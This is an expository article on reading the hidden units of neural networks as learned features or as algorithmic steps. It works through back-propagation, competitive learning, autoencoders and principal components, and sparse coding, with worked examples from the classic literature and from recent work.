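# Reading the hidden units of trained neural networks as learned features or as steps of an algorithm

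## What is a hidden unit, and in what two ways is it read?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many small computing elements, called units or neurons, joined by connections of different strengths. Some units take their values from the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and others give the network's answer. The hidden units lie between these, and nobody specifies what they should represent. After training, some hidden units respond to properties of the data that a person can recognise, such as an edge or a face, and some hold intermediate results that later units use. Researchers have examined hidden units since the 1980s, first in networks with a handful of them and now in language models with millions. They describe what they find either as features the network has learned or as steps of an algorithm it carries out. These descriptions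 are easy to confuse and do not always agree.

### From inputs to an output

In the simplest arrangement the units sit in layers, with the inputs at the bottom, one or more hidden layers above them, and the outputs on top. Each connection carries a number, its weight. A unit multiplies every value that arrives from below by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, and adds a constant of its own, the bias. A positive bias keeps the unit on unless something turns it off, while a negative bias acts as a threshold that the inputs have to overcome. The unit then passes the total through a nonlinearity, a fixed curve that is not a straight line. In symbols, for unit *j* with inputs *y*ᵢ:

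*x*ⱼ = Σᵢ *w*ⱼᵢ *y*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ, and *y*ⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*ⱼ))

This curve, the logistic function, turns any total into a value between 0 and 1, which is the unit's activation on the given input. The bend in the curve matters because a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can.

Training starts from small random weights and improves them by gradient descent. The procedure runs an example through the network, compares the output with a target, and measures the error as half the squared difference, summed over the output units. It then works out how the error would change if each weight rose a little, and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error. Output units have targets, so their share of the calculation is easy. Hidden units have none. Back-propagation, the method that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations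 by back-propagating errors*, made widely known, deals with this by sending error signals backwards through the network:

- for an output unit with target *t*ⱼ, δⱼ = (*t*ⱼ − *y*ⱼ) *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ)
- for a hidden unit, δⱼ = *y*ⱼ(1 − *y*ⱼ) Σₖ δₖ *w*ₖⱼ, where *k* runs over the units that it feeds

Each weight changes in proportion to δⱼ*y*ᵢ, the error signal at the unit it leads to times the activation of the unit it comes from. Training therefore adjusts a hidden unit only according to its effect on later units. If the unit comes to match a property that a person would name, that is a by-product of lowering the error, since the formula has no term for such a match. The weights start at random values because, if they all began equal, hidden units with the same connections would receive identical signals and remain copies of one another.

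In training with labels, someone has attached a target to each example, such as "dog" to a photograph of a dog. In training without labels, the target comes from the data itself. The network may have to reconstruct its input from a smaller hidden layer, or predict the next word of a text, which is how large language models get most of their training. Back-propagation works the same way whether the targets come from labels or from the data. Units can also compete to respond to each input, a method called competitive learning.

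Rumelhart and colleagues define hidden units as those whose "actual or desired states are not specified by the task". They argue that this excludes the "feature analysers" of the perceptron, a learning machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. The feature analysers also sat between input and output, but a designer fixed their incoming connections by hand, and training adjusted only the connections that came after. In both cases, the input and the weights fully determine a unit's value. But a designer who sets a unit's incoming weights already knows what the unit detects, whereas somebody has to find this out afterwards if gradient descent sets them.

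### Where "feature detector" comes from

The habit of naming an element after whatever excites it comes from the physiology of vision. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of the frog's optic nerve and sorted them into detectors of sustained contrast, convexity, moving edges and dimming. They named each kind for the quality that excited it most. They thanked Oliver Selfridge, whose mechanical pattern recognisers had helped to prompt the work. Selfridge's *Pandemonium* (1959) described a recogniser built from "quasi-independent modules" working in parallel. He called the modules demons, and each of the lower ones tested for one feature of the pattern.

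Most people now associate the phrase with the cells described by Hubel and Wiesel (1962) in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*. Many of these cells fired for a slit of light at one orientation, and turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to greatly weaken or abolish the response. By 1977, when Mollon wrote *Neural Analysis*, the list of such detectors was already very long. Mollon warned that an experimenter can never be sure of having tried every stimulus that might excite a cell as strongly, or more so, and this applies equally to artificial units.

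### A network with one hidden unit

That worry doesn't apply to a network small enough to test on every possible input. The standard example computes exclusive-or. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and its output should be 1 when exactly one input is 1.

An output unit wired directly to the two inputs cannot compute exclusive-or, which requires it to come on when exactly one input is on. Such a unit has weights *a* and *b* and comes on when the weighted sum of its inputs (1 for on, 0 for off) exceeds a threshold *t*. It must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* is at least 0. It must come on for either input alone, so *a* and *b* each exceed *t*. But then *a* + *b* exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit also comes on when both inputs are on, when it should stay off.

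One hidden unit repairs the fault. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, a longer chapter from the same year as their paper, first give a solution with weights set by hand. Each input sends +1 to the hidden unit, whose threshold is 1.5, and +1 to the output unit, whose threshold is 0.5. The hidden unit sends −2 to the output. It comes on only when both inputs are on, and then it cancels their combined push. The output unit treats it as one more input, and with that third input the problem becomes solvable. (Under the stricter definition this middle unit is a feature analyser, since its designers chose its weights.)

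Then they let back-propagation find the weights. After 558 sweeps through the four patterns, the network had solved the problem, but with a different arrangement. Every weight was negative: about −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. Both biases were positive, so each unit was on unless something turned it off. The hidden unit came on only when neither input was on, and it then switched the output off. When both inputs were on, the hidden unit was off, and the inputs' direct connections switched the output off.

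Small integer weights and biases reproduce the arrangement. The hidden unit has a bias of +1 and a weight of −2 from each input. The output unit has a bias of +3, a weight of −2 from each input and a weight of −4 from the hidden unit. Each unit comes on when its bias and weighted inputs add up to more than zero.

| Inputs | Hand-set: hidden unit | Hand-set: total at output (threshold 0.5) | Trained arrangement: hidden unit | Trained arrangement: total at output (threshold 0) | Output |
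|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | off | 0 | on | 3 − 4 = −1 | off |
| 0, 1 | off | 1 | off | 3 − 2 = 1 | on |
| 1, 0 | off | 1 | off | 3 − 2 = 1 | on |
| 1, 1 | on | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | off | 3 − 2 − 2 = −1 | off |

The hidden unit in the trained network has two correct descriptions. It is a feature detector, because its incoming weights make it detect when both inputs are off. This description rests on the unit's receptive field, the inputs that drive it. The unit is also a step in an algorithm, because its outgoing weight makes it veto the output. Without the hidden unit, the output would compute "not both", which is wrong only when both inputs are off, and the veto corrects that case. To describe the unit as a step, we look at its projective field, the later units that it drives.

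The feature a hidden unit detects and the step it performs do not determine each other. The hand-set and trained hidden units both perform a veto, but they detect opposite conditions. One feature can also serve two steps. If the trained hidden unit is also connected to a second output with a positive weight, the same feature vetoes one answer and triggers another.

Rumelhart and colleagues ran the problem hundreds of times, and training failed twice, both times in a version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. In these failures, one input turned on both hidden units, whose effects on the output cancelled, leaving the output at 0.5 for two of the four patterns. Further training only made the weights larger. Extra hidden units made learning quicker. Yves Chauvin, a student in the laboratory, found that networks with two hidden units needed about 245 presentations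 on average, while those with thirty-two needed about 120. But the networks that learn fastest are harder to read, because they have far more units than the task requires and can divide the task among them in more ways.

### Layers as descriptions and layers as memory

The same two readings apply to whole layers as well as single units. Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville describe both in the first chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning* (2016).

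On the description reading, each layer restates the input in more useful terms than the layer before. An image network starts from pixels, then represents edges, corners and contours, and parts of objects in successive layers, until the output can identify the object. This resembles Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex, in which cells with simple receptive fields feed cells with more complex ones. By 1977, Mollon judged that model probably untenable, partly because some complex cells responded sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, which is hard to explain if complex cells get all their input from simple ones. Arranging detectors in order of complexity therefore does not show that each level is built from the one below.

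On the program reading, a layer is the state of a computer's memory after another batch of instructions has run in parallel. Later instructions can use the results of earlier ones, so a deeper network can run a longer program. Networks that add binary numbers or count how many inputs are on are natural candidates for this reading.

The two readings lead to different expectations. If a layer describes the input, its activations should track properties that one could name without knowing how the network works, and should do so wherever those properties occur. If a layer is a step in a procedure, its activations should encode an intermediate result that later units use as the procedure requires. Changing that encoded value should change the network's output in the same way that changing the intermediate result would change the procedure's answer.

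A unit can fit one reading and not the other. Suppose the exclusive-or network had an extra hidden unit that detects "both inputs are on" perfectly but has an outgoing weight of zero. That unit would represent a feature but perform no step. Conversely, Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville point out that a program also stores values that help organise its work but are unrelated to the content of the input, such as a counter or pointer. Someone looking only for features would find a unit that stores such a value meaningless, or would give it a misleading name based on whatever inputs happened to activate it. Still, every activation in a layered network is a function of the input, so one can always construct some property that a unit tracks. But if the property can only be stated by describing the procedure, the program reading explains the unit.

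The number of concept levels can also differ from the number of layers. The textbook's example is a face with one eye in shadow. A system may detect one eye, infer a face, and then use the face to infer the second eye. There are only two levels of concepts, eyes and faces, but the computation has 2*n* layers if the system refines its estimate of each concept *n* times. The number of steps also depends on what counts as a single step. A logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum and passes it through the logistic function, has depth three if multiplication, addition and the logistic function are the basic operations, and depth one if the whole regression is a basic operation.

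### One unit or many

So far, the single unit has been the thing to interpret. That suits a local representation, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart define in *Distributed Representations* as one computing element for each thing represented. In a distributed representation, each thing is represented by a pattern of activity over many elements, and each element helps represent many things.

Their example is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. With a local code, training strengthens the connection from the chimpanzee unit to "likes onions" and leaves the gorilla unit's connection unchanged. With a distributed code, units 1 and 2 might be on for every ape, units 3 and 4 only for chimpanzees, and units 5 and 6 only for gorillas. Training adds 1 to the connection from each active unit to "likes onions". The chimpanzee pattern now sends it a total of 4, and the gorilla pattern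 sends it 2, even though the network has learned nothing about gorillas. If the network then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions, training lowers the weights from units 1 and 2, leaving the fact stored in the weights from units 3 and 4.

In such a network, a feature or a step can belong to a pattern across a group of units, even though each unit looks vague when examined alone. No single unit represents "chimpanzee" or the fact about onions. A layer may even store more features than it has units by using overlapping patterns, which is called superposition. Hinton and colleagues grant that local codes are easier to think about, especially for whoever wired the network, but they warn that "this understanding can often be illusory" when the network's behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting units.

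## How do units become feature detectors when the data carry no labels?

Unlike back-propagation, competitive learning needs no target output or error signal. Several hidden units receive the same inputs. The unit that responds most strongly to a pattern wins, and only its weights change, so it responds even more strongly to that pattern next time. After many patterns, different units respond to different groups of similar patterns. In *Feature Discovery by Competitive Learning* (1985), Rumelhart and Zipser worked out which features such units learn to detect. The paper became a chapter of Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986).

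The idea was by then more than a decade old. Christoph von der Malsburg had proposed the learning rule in 1973, and Kunihiko Fukushima, Stephen Grossberg and Teuvo Kohonen had developed related systems.

### The winner's update

Rumelhart and Zipser divide a layer into clusters. Within a cluster, the unit with the largest weighted input takes the value 1 and all the others take the value 0. The representation is therefore local. Inputs are also 0 or 1, no weight is negative, and each unit's weights add up to 1. When pattern *k* appears and unit *j* wins, the weight from each input *i* changes by

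Δ*w*ᵢⱼ = *g* (*c*ᵢₖ / *n*ₖ − *w*ᵢⱼ)

Here *c*ᵢₖ is 1 if input *i* is on in the pattern and 0 if it is off, *n*ₖ is the number of inputs that are on, and *g* is a small fraction. The rule removes a fraction *g* of each of the winner's weights and adds the total removed back in equal shares to its weights from the inputs that are on. The losers' weights don't change.

Suppose there are four inputs and two units, *g* is 0.1, and inputs 1 and 2 are on. Unit A wins because its weights from those inputs add up to 0.7, while unit B's add up to 0.3. Each of unit A's weights then shrinks by a tenth, for a total of 0.1, and its weights from inputs 1 and 2 each gain 0.05.

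| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Response to the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A before | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Unit A after | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
| Unit B (unchanged) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

The fixed total prevents one class from absorbing every pattern. Rosenblatt met this problem in the 1950s, when he tried to make a perceptron sort patterns into two classes with no teacher. His first rule raised the weights from inputs that were on when the perceptron responded, and lowered the weights from inputs that were on when it did not. Because the weights could grow without limit, whichever class started with more patterns received more reinforcement and eventually absorbed the rest. Rosenblatt solved this by shrinking all the weights by a fixed fraction before each increase, which made an even split stable.

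Geometrically, each input is an axis and each pattern is a point. If all patterns have the same number of inputs on, they lie on a sphere centred on the origin. A unit's weights, suitably scaled, also give a point on or near that sphere. The unit nearest to a pattern wins and moves a fraction *g* of the way towards it. If the patterns form well-separated clumps, and there are as many units as clumps, each unit should end up near the middle of one clump. Rumelhart and Zipser point out that this picture is only approximate, because the rule fixes the sum of a unit's weights rather than the length of its weight vector.

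### Where the weights settle

The rule reaches an equilibrium when the average change in each weight is zero. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that pattern *k* appears, and *v*ⱼₖ the probability that unit *j* wins when it does. The condition is

Σₖ *p*ₖ *v*ⱼₖ *g* (*c*ᵢₖ / *n*ₖ − *w*ᵢⱼ) = 0

and solving for the weight gives

*w*ᵢⱼ = (Σₖ *p*ₖ *v*ⱼₖ *c*ᵢₖ / *n*ₖ) / (Σₖ *p*ₖ *v*ⱼₖ)

The denominator is the probability that unit *j* wins at all. If every pattern has the same number *n* of inputs on, the numerator is 1/*n* times the probability that unit *j* wins while input *i* is on. So

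*w*ᵢⱼ = (1/*n*) × P(input *i* is on, given that unit *j* wins)

If a unit wins equally often for two patterns, one with inputs 1 and 2 on and the other with inputs 2 and 3 on, its weights from inputs 1, 2 and 3 settle at 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Input 2 gets twice the weight of the others because it is on whenever the unit wins, while inputs 1 and 3 are each on half the time.

A large weight means that the input is usually on when the unit wins, which does not make the input distinctive. An input that is on in every pattern ends up with the largest possible weight in every unit, yet it has no influence on which unit wins. The winner depends only on the differences between units' weights, so reading a feature off one unit's weights can mislead.

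The equation has many solutions, some more stable than others. At equilibrium, a unit's response to a pattern depends on how much that pattern overlaps, on average, with the patterns for which the unit wins. If each unit's patterns overlap heavily with one another and little with those of other units, the winner responds much more strongly than its competitors, and a chance run of patterns is unlikely to change which unit wins. If the data don't form such groups, the same pattern can activate different units at different times. Grossberg had proved that a very similar system reaches a perfectly stable classification when the patterns are sparse enough or the units numerous enough, but most of Rumelhart and Zipser's experiments did not meet those conditions.

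### Halves of a grid

Their simplest experiment used one cluster of two units and sixteen inputs, which they thought of as a 4 by 4 grid. Each pattern turned on two neighbouring points, which gives 24 possible patterns. After 400 presentations, one unit responded to pairs in one half of the grid and the other unit to pairs in the other half. The border between the halves usually ran horizontally or vertically, and occasionally diagonally.

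The network's wiring gives its sixteen inputs no order, so the grid's layout exists only in the statistics of which inputs come on together. Pairs close together on the grid often share a point, and that overlap is enough for the learning rule to recover the layout.

For patterns like these, Rumelhart and Zipser showed that the most stable arrangement minimises Σⱼ *B*ⱼ/*N*ⱼ. Here *N*ⱼ is the number of patterns for which unit *j* wins, and *B*ⱼ counts the overlaps between these patterns and those that activate other units. With two units, *B* is the same for both, so the sum is *B*(1/*N*₁ + 1/*N*₂). This sum is small when the border between the two units' patterns is short and each unit wins the same number of patterns. A straight cut through the middle of the grid divides the patterns equally and has a short border, which only 4 of the 24 pairs straddle.

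"Left half", "right half", "top half" and "bottom half" are all real regularities in these data. Which of them a unit detects depends on its starting weights and on the order in which the patterns arrive. A unit can also end up with no sensible one-feature name. In a run with four units, three settled on compact squares, but the fourth responded to two separate patches and was still doing so after 4,000 presentations. That state was stable, though not quite the best by the researchers' own measure.

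Several clusters that divide the grid differently would together locate a pair more precisely than any one of them. But nothing in the rule makes clusters differ. Mozer observed in *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* that they often all arrive at the same division when one division is clearly the best. Mozer's remedy is to subtract the winner's weights from the input and pass the remainder to the next cluster. Given four points at the corners of a wide rectangle, the first cluster separates left from right and the next separates top from bottom. Each point then has its own combination of winners, which is a small distributed code.

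### Letters, words and units that never win

Rumelhart and Zipser next drew letters as dots on a 7 by 14 grid, with room for two letters side by side.

| Patterns | Units in the cluster | What the units came to detect |
|---|---|---|
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 2 | A or B in one position (first in some runs, second in others) |
| AA, AB, BA, BB | 4 | One whole string each |
| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 2 | A or B in the first position |
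| AA, AB, AC, AD, BA, BB, BC, BD | 4 | A, B, C or D in the second position |
| A, B, S, E (one letter at a time) | 2 | A and E together, B and S together |

On the same four strings, two units become letter detectors and four units become word detectors. The experimenters determined which features appeared by choosing the size of the cluster, but someone who examined only the trained four-unit network might conclude that words are the natural features of the data. The strings in the middle rows have structure at two levels, and again the number of units determines which level the cluster detects. In the last row, where there are fewer units than letters, the units detect shapes that similar letters share.

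The weights of the letter detectors match the equilibrium formula. A unit that detects A in the first position also has substantial weight on the second position, but the competing unit has the same weights there, so the second letter cannot affect which unit wins. Dots that belong to both A and B are on twice as often as dots that belong to only one of them, and they have twice the weight.

These experiments also showed that some units may never learn. Letters cover little of the grid, and some inputs never come on. A unit that starts with most of its weight on those inputs may never win, and only winners learn. Rumelhart and Zipser tried two remedies. In "leaky learning", the losing units' weights also move towards the pattern, at about a tenth of the winner's rate, until they are close enough for the units to start winning. In the other, a unit becomes more sensitive each time it loses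 and less sensitive each time it wins. The two gave much the same results, although Rumelhart and Zipser warned that changing sensitivities might distort the competition in some circumstances.

Mozer preferred to add a penalty to the error that the network minimises, for units that win more or less often than an equal share, and then gradually reduce the penalty to zero. Pressure towards equal shares helps every unit start learning, but it should not influence the final grouping because real groups may differ in size.

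### Horizontal and vertical lines

Rumelhart and Zipser wanted units that distinguish horizontal from vertical lines, but their first attempt failed. They used twelve patterns, the six horizontal and six vertical lines that cross a 6 by 6 grid from edge to edge.

One cluster of two units cannot do this. The six horizontal lines together cover each point of the grid exactly once, so a unit's total input from them is the sum of its weights, which is 1 for both units. One unit therefore cannot receive more input than the other from every horizontal line.

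The researchers had a more modest hope, that one cluster would divide the vertical lines between its two units and respond equally to the horizontal ones, while another cluster did the reverse. A further layer could then compare the clusters. Instead, each unit in a cluster typically responded to three horizontal lines and three vertical ones, which discards the information that the next layer would need.

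The rule measures similarity by shared inputs. Parallel lines share none, while every horizontal line crosses every vertical line at one point, so by this measure a horizontal line is more similar to any vertical line than to another horizontal one, even though parallel lines look alike to people. If all twelve lines are equally common, the equilibrium formula gives each unit an input of 1/4 from each of its own six lines and 1/12 from each of the other six, so every line has a clear winner. Half the lines would produce ties in the arrangement the researchers had hoped for.

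Other useful distinctions also separate patterns that overlap heavily. One is parity, which is whether the number of inputs that are on is odd or even. Changing any single input changes the parity, so two patterns that differ in only one input belong to opposite classes.

To fix the line experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser changed the data but kept the same learning rule. They doubled the width of the grid and showed the line on the right half. On the left half, they showed the top horizontal line whenever the right-hand line was horizontal, and the leftmost vertical line whenever it was vertical. Any two patterns of the same orientation now overlapped because they shared the line on the left.

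With two units, the repair worked only while the added pattern was present. One unit responded to vertical lines and the other to horizontal lines, but both relied entirely on the left half of the input. Each point on the right belongs to one vertical and one horizontal line, so it is on equally often whichever unit wins, and all the right-hand weights became equal. When the experimenters removed the added pattern, the units responded at random.

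With four units, the network kept sorting the lines the same way after the added pattern disappeared. Two of the units divided the vertical lines between them, three each, and the other two divided the horizontal lines. A unit that wins for only three vertical lines has more weight on the points of those three than on the rest of the right half, so it can recognise them without the added pattern.

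The complete network had three layers: the inputs, two clusters of four units, and one cluster of two units on top. The two middle clusters generally grouped the lines differently. Each line turned on one unit in each middle cluster, so the top layer received a pair of active units, much like the pairs of points in the first grid experiment. Pairs for vertical lines overlapped with one another but never with pairs for horizontal lines. One top unit came to respond to every vertical line and the other to every horizontal line, and both kept doing so without the added pattern. If both middle clusters had divided the vertical lines into the same two groups of three, the pairs for one group would have shared no units with the pairs for the other, and overlap could not have joined them.

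The network works in two stages. The middle layer identifies which small group of parallel lines contains the current line, and the top layer combines the groups that share an orientation. Each middle unit is a feature detector because of its receptive field, and its projective field also makes it a step in the procedure. The top units get information about the line only from the middle layer, so they have to use its result.

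It is less clear whether the network learned the procedure without labels. No unit had a target, nothing compared the output with a correct answer, and the same learning rule operated throughout. But the added pattern took one of two forms depending on the line's orientation, which is the information a label would carry. Rumelhart and Zipser called it a teaching stimulus and compared it to training pigeons to peck a key of a certain colour by first pairing that colour with a situation in which they already peck. The experimenters supplied the distinction between the orientations, and competition divided the lines among the middle units in a way that kept the distinction available later.

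In an earlier version with letters, the added pattern influenced the grouping more than the letters' shapes did. Two units shown A, B, S and E had grouped A with E and B with S. When the strings were AA, BA, SB and EB, with the second letter as the teaching stimulus, the units grouped A with B and S with E. They kept this grouping when the first letter appeared alone.

Timing can also link patterns that do not overlap. In *Learning Invariance from Transformation Sequences*, Földiák (1991) trained a network on sequences of patterns undergoing a change such as a shift in position. A learning rule that used only local information made the network's response insensitive to the shift. The rule groups patterns that follow one another, without class labels.

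### Competing units since 2018

Back-propagation soon became the usual way to train hidden units, but it is an unlikely account of how the brain learns because each connection needs information from distant parts of the network. In *Unsupervised Learning by Competing Hidden Units*, Krotov and Hopfield (2018) returned to competition between units to see whether a local learning rule could produce features as useful as those from back-propagation.

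Their practical version of the rule ranks the hidden units by their response to each example. The top-ranked unit moves towards the example, as in ordinary competitive learning. A single lower-ranked unit moves away by a smaller amount, and the others don't move. A decay term keeps each unit's weights at a fixed length, so in the simplest case the weight vectors lie exactly on a sphere.

The main test used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network had 784 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 10 outputs, one for each digit. Krotov and Hopfield (2019) trained the hidden units on the images alone, froze their weights, and then used labels to train only the connections to the outputs. They report an error of 1.46 percent on new digits, against about 1.5 percent for a network of the same size trained entirely with back-propagation.

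When the researchers switched off the part of the rule that moves one unit away, leaving essentially plain competitive learning, the error rose to 2.02 percent. All the weights became positive, and the hidden units turned into templates of whole digits. With that part restored, units also acquired negative weights, which record where ink is absent. Some of them responded to parts of digits, such as a slanted line with a gap, and one counted in favour of a 5 and against a 0. The network classified a digit from the activity of many units, so its representation was distributed, whereas Rumelhart and Zipser's clusters had produced local ones.

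The match with back-propagation holds only for simple images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the competing units had an error of 49.25 percent, compared with 44.74 percent for back-propagation. Krotov and Hopfield tried only one hidden layer and did not know whether stacking more would help. Labels also indirectly influenced the hidden units, because the researchers chose the rule's settings by comparing classification errors on held-out digits.

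Later work confirms that what units learn depends heavily on how they compete. Many local rules build on Donald Hebb's proposal that a connection grows stronger when the units at both ends are active together. According to *Advancing the Biological Plausibility and Efficacy of Hebbian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025), units that learn this way without competition usually converge on the same dominant features. Duplicates can appear even with competition. *Context association in pyramidal neurons through local synaptic plasticity in apical dendrites* describes a variant of Krotov and Hopfield's rule that updated several winners at once. Several units ended up tuned to the same feature value, probably because every winner moved towards the whole input. *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction* (2026) uses softer competition, in which each unit learns according to its share of the layer's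 total response, so weaker units still learn a little, much as in leaky learning.

Much of the recent research follows Krotov and Hopfield in learning features from unlabelled data and training a separate classifier on labels. *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) extends this approach to a hierarchy of visual layers, where gradient descent trains only the final readout. *Supervised Hebbian Class Networks* (2026) uses class labels to guide the hidden layers as well, but still without back-propagation.

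*DDCL* (2026), short for Deep Dual Competitive Learning, uses back-propagation to train competing units. In ordinary competitive learning, each group's centre exists only as a unit's incoming weights, and errors measured later in the network cannot adjust it. DDCL makes the centres part of the layer's output so that these errors can adjust them. What a unit detects can then depend on how later layers use it, as well as on which patterns overlap.

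## Which regularities does an unlabelled training task put into the hidden layer?

Competing units group patterns by how much the patterns overlap. Back-propagation can also train a network on unlabelled data, with reconstruction or prediction as the task. A network learns nothing useful from reproducing its input if the hidden layer can copy everything through unchanged. Designers therefore use few hidden units or penalise having many active at once. Both this restriction and the data affect what the units encode.

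### Copying through three units

The smallest standard example is the encoder problem, which Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski posed in 1985. Rumelhart and colleagues ran a version with eight inputs, three hidden units and eight outputs. Exactly one input is on at a time, and the network should turn on the output in the same position.

Three units that are each on or off have 2³ = 8 combinations, just enough for eight patterns. Training often found this binary code, but the run that Rumelhart and colleagues printed also used half-values:

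| Input that is on | Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Hidden unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

When unit 2 is on, the activations of the other two units lie at the four corners of a square, and when it is off, they lie at the midpoints of the square's sides. Each output unit only compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it needs a plane that separates its own code from the other seven. Such planes exist for this arrangement, as they do for the corners of a cube. In a harder problem, four patterns had to pass through a single hidden unit, which learned activations of about 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.

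Unit 2 turns on for inputs 2, 3, 4 and 5, which share nothing that distinguishes them from the other inputs. Any two of the eight patterns differ in exactly two places, so no pair is more alike than another, and different starting weights could have produced a different grouping. The only regularity in these data is that exactly one input is on at a time, which allows 8 of the 256 possible patterns. No single unit detects this regularity, although the network as a whole uses it.

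### The subspace is fixed, but the units are not

In most data, input variables vary together, and a narrow hidden layer can represent them compactly by encoding what they share. For a linear autoencoder, a network without a nonlinearity that learns to reproduce its input, we can determine exactly what the hidden layer encodes. The network reconstructs an input *x* as *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *W*₁ holds the weights into the hidden layer and *W*₂ the weights out of it. Training minimises the average squared distance between *x* and its reconstruction.

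Suppose a network with two inputs and one hidden unit is trained to reproduce four equally common patterns: (3, 1), (1, 3), (−3, −1) and (−1, −3). The hidden unit carries only one number, so every reconstruction falls on a single line, and the choice of line determines the error.

| Hidden unit's activation | Best reconstruction of (3, 1) | Average squared error over the four patterns |
|---|---|---|
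| *x*₁ | (3, 1.8) | 3.2 |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | (2, 2) | 2 |
| *x*₁ − *x*₂ | (1, −1) | 8 |

The variance of these points is 8 along the diagonal where the inputs agree and 2 across it, so a unit that keeps the diagonal direction loses only a variance of 2. The direction of greatest variance is the first principal component of the data. The second is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to the first, and so on. The error equals the variance in the lost directions, so a network with *k* hidden units has the lowest error when it keeps the first *k* components, which span the principal subspace. Baldi and Hornik (1989), in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis*, proved that the error has no minimum other than the one that keeps this subspace. At every other point where the gradient is zero, some change to the weights lowers the error.

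This result says nothing about what any one unit encodes. Let *A* be any invertible *k* by *k* matrix, and replace *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹. Then

(*W*₂*A*⁻¹)(*AW*₁)*x* = *W*₂(*A*⁻¹*A*)*W*₁*x* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*

The new hidden units are mixtures of the old ones, and the reconstruction hasn't changed. To see this in the example, add a third input that is always 0 and a second hidden unit. The hidden layer can now store every pattern perfectly, in any of these ways among infinitely many others:

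| Hidden unit 1 | Hidden unit 2 | Activations for (3, 1, 0) | How the outputs recover *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | 3, 1 | *h*₁ and *h*₂ |
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ − *x*₂ | 4, 2 | (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/2 and (*h*₁ − *h*₂)/2 |
| 2*x*₁ + *x*₂ | *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 7, 4 | *h*₁ − *h*₂ and 2*h*₂ − *h*₁ |

Someone examining the units would find one layer tidy and another meaningless, even though the error is zero in every row. The task determines the plane in which the hidden activations represent the data, but the axes depend on accidents of training. This argument requires the hidden units to be linear, because a nonlinearity applied to each unit separately distinguishes the units' own axes from other directions.

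### Sixteen units for a patch of photograph

Cottrell, Munro and Zipser, in *Learning Internal Representations from Gray-Scale Images*, used a network with nonlinear hidden units to reconstruct a real photograph. The network had 64 inputs for an 8 by 8 patch of pixels, 16 hidden units and 64 outputs. They trained it on 150,000 patches drawn at random from one picture of a research group. They then passed the whole picture through the network patch by patch, rounding each hidden activation to one of a few values, and measured the reconstruction error as a percentage of the picture's squared intensity.

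With 16 possible values per hidden unit, the picture took up 1 bit per pixel instead of 8, and the error was 0.68 percent. With 32 values the error fell to 0.47 percent, though the stripes on one man's shirt disappeared. Doubling the number of hidden units brought them back. The network also reproduced pictures it had not been trained on. For one of these, a picture of a Cadillac, the error was 0.76 percent at 1.5 bits per pixel. The researchers doubted that the network would work well on a page of text, because it had learned the statistics of a particular kind of image.

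Cottrell and colleagues could not derive what the hidden units encoded, so they compared the units with principal components. The activations mostly stayed in the middle of the nonlinear curve, where it is almost straight, and a linear version of the network gave compatible results. But the hidden units all had about the same variance and contributed about equally to the reconstruction, whereas the variances of successive principal components typically fall by orders of magnitude. They conjectured that the units span the space of the first several principal components, rotated so that the variance is spread evenly, which the mixing argument allows. They added that the fit might be only approximate, because the curve limits how large an activation can be.

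### Few active units at a time

Hinton and McClelland, in *Learning Representations by Recirculation*, noted that an encoder network can combine reconstruction with some other constraint on the hidden units. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of Simple-Cell Receptive Field Properties by Learning a Sparse Code for Natural Images*, chose the constraint that few units should be active for any one image. For each patch they minimised

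*E* = Σₚ (*I*ₚ − Σᵢ *a*ᵢ*φ*ᵢₚ)² + *λ* Σᵢ *S*(*a*ᵢ/*σ*)

Here *I*ₚ is the brightness of pixel *p*, *a*ᵢ is the activation of unit *i*, and *φ*ᵢ is the pattern of light and dark that the unit adds to the reconstruction. The first term is the reconstruction error. In the second, *S* is a penalty that grows with the size of the activation, such as its absolute value, *σ* sets the scale, and *λ* sets the weight of sparseness relative to accuracy. Training alternates between finding the activations that minimise *E* for the current patch, with the patterns *φ* held fixed, and changing the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error. The researchers also controlled the size of the patterns, since training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the patterns large and the activations tiny.

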